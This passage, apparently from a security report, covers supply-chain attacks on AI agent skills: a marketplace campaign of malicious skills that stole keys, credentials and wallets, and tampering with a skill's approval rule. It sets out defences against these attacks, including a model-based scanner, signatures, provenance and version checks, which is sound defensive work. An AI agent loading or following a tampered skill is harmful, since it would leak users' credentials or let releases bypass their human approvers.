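Attackers can publish a harmful skill or alter one that people already trust. Jiang and colleagues describe the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a public marketplace and stole access keys, browser credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A company's private collection is also a tempting target because, as Bakal points out, skills can reveal deployment procedures and access patterns to anyone who breaks into the registry.

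Scanning can find some malicious skills before anyone installs them. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that compares a skill's behaviour with its stated purpose, using a language model small enough to run on a company's own computers. On a measure that accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, the scanner scored 0.807 out of 1 on a benchmark that included confirmed malicious skills from real marketplaces, and 0.905 and 0.966 on two other benchmarks.

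But the scanner checks for behaviour such as data theft and unauthorised commands. If someone replaces the approver's name in the release skill, it may find no suspicious behaviour. An enforcement point with its own copy of the approval rule could still block the release.

A digital signature can reveal that someone has altered a skill. When the maintainer publishes the skill, software computes a hash of all its files and signs the hash with the maintainer's private key. Before an agent loads the skill, the runtime recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If even one character of the description or approval rule has changed, the check fails and the runtime can refuse to load the skill.

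A skill's provenance records where it came from, who changed it and who reviewed each change. It can show whether the payments team agreed to the new approver, while a signature can show only that the platform team published the current version. A dishonest maintainer or a thief with the signing key could publish a harmful version with a valid signature, so changes to approval rules should need a second person's approval. The catalogue needs its own protection because a skill's signature doesn't cover the owner or tier that the agent looks up there.

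A valid signature doesn't show that a skill is current either. Month-old copies like those at Yahoo would still pass the signature check, so the runtime has to check the version as well.
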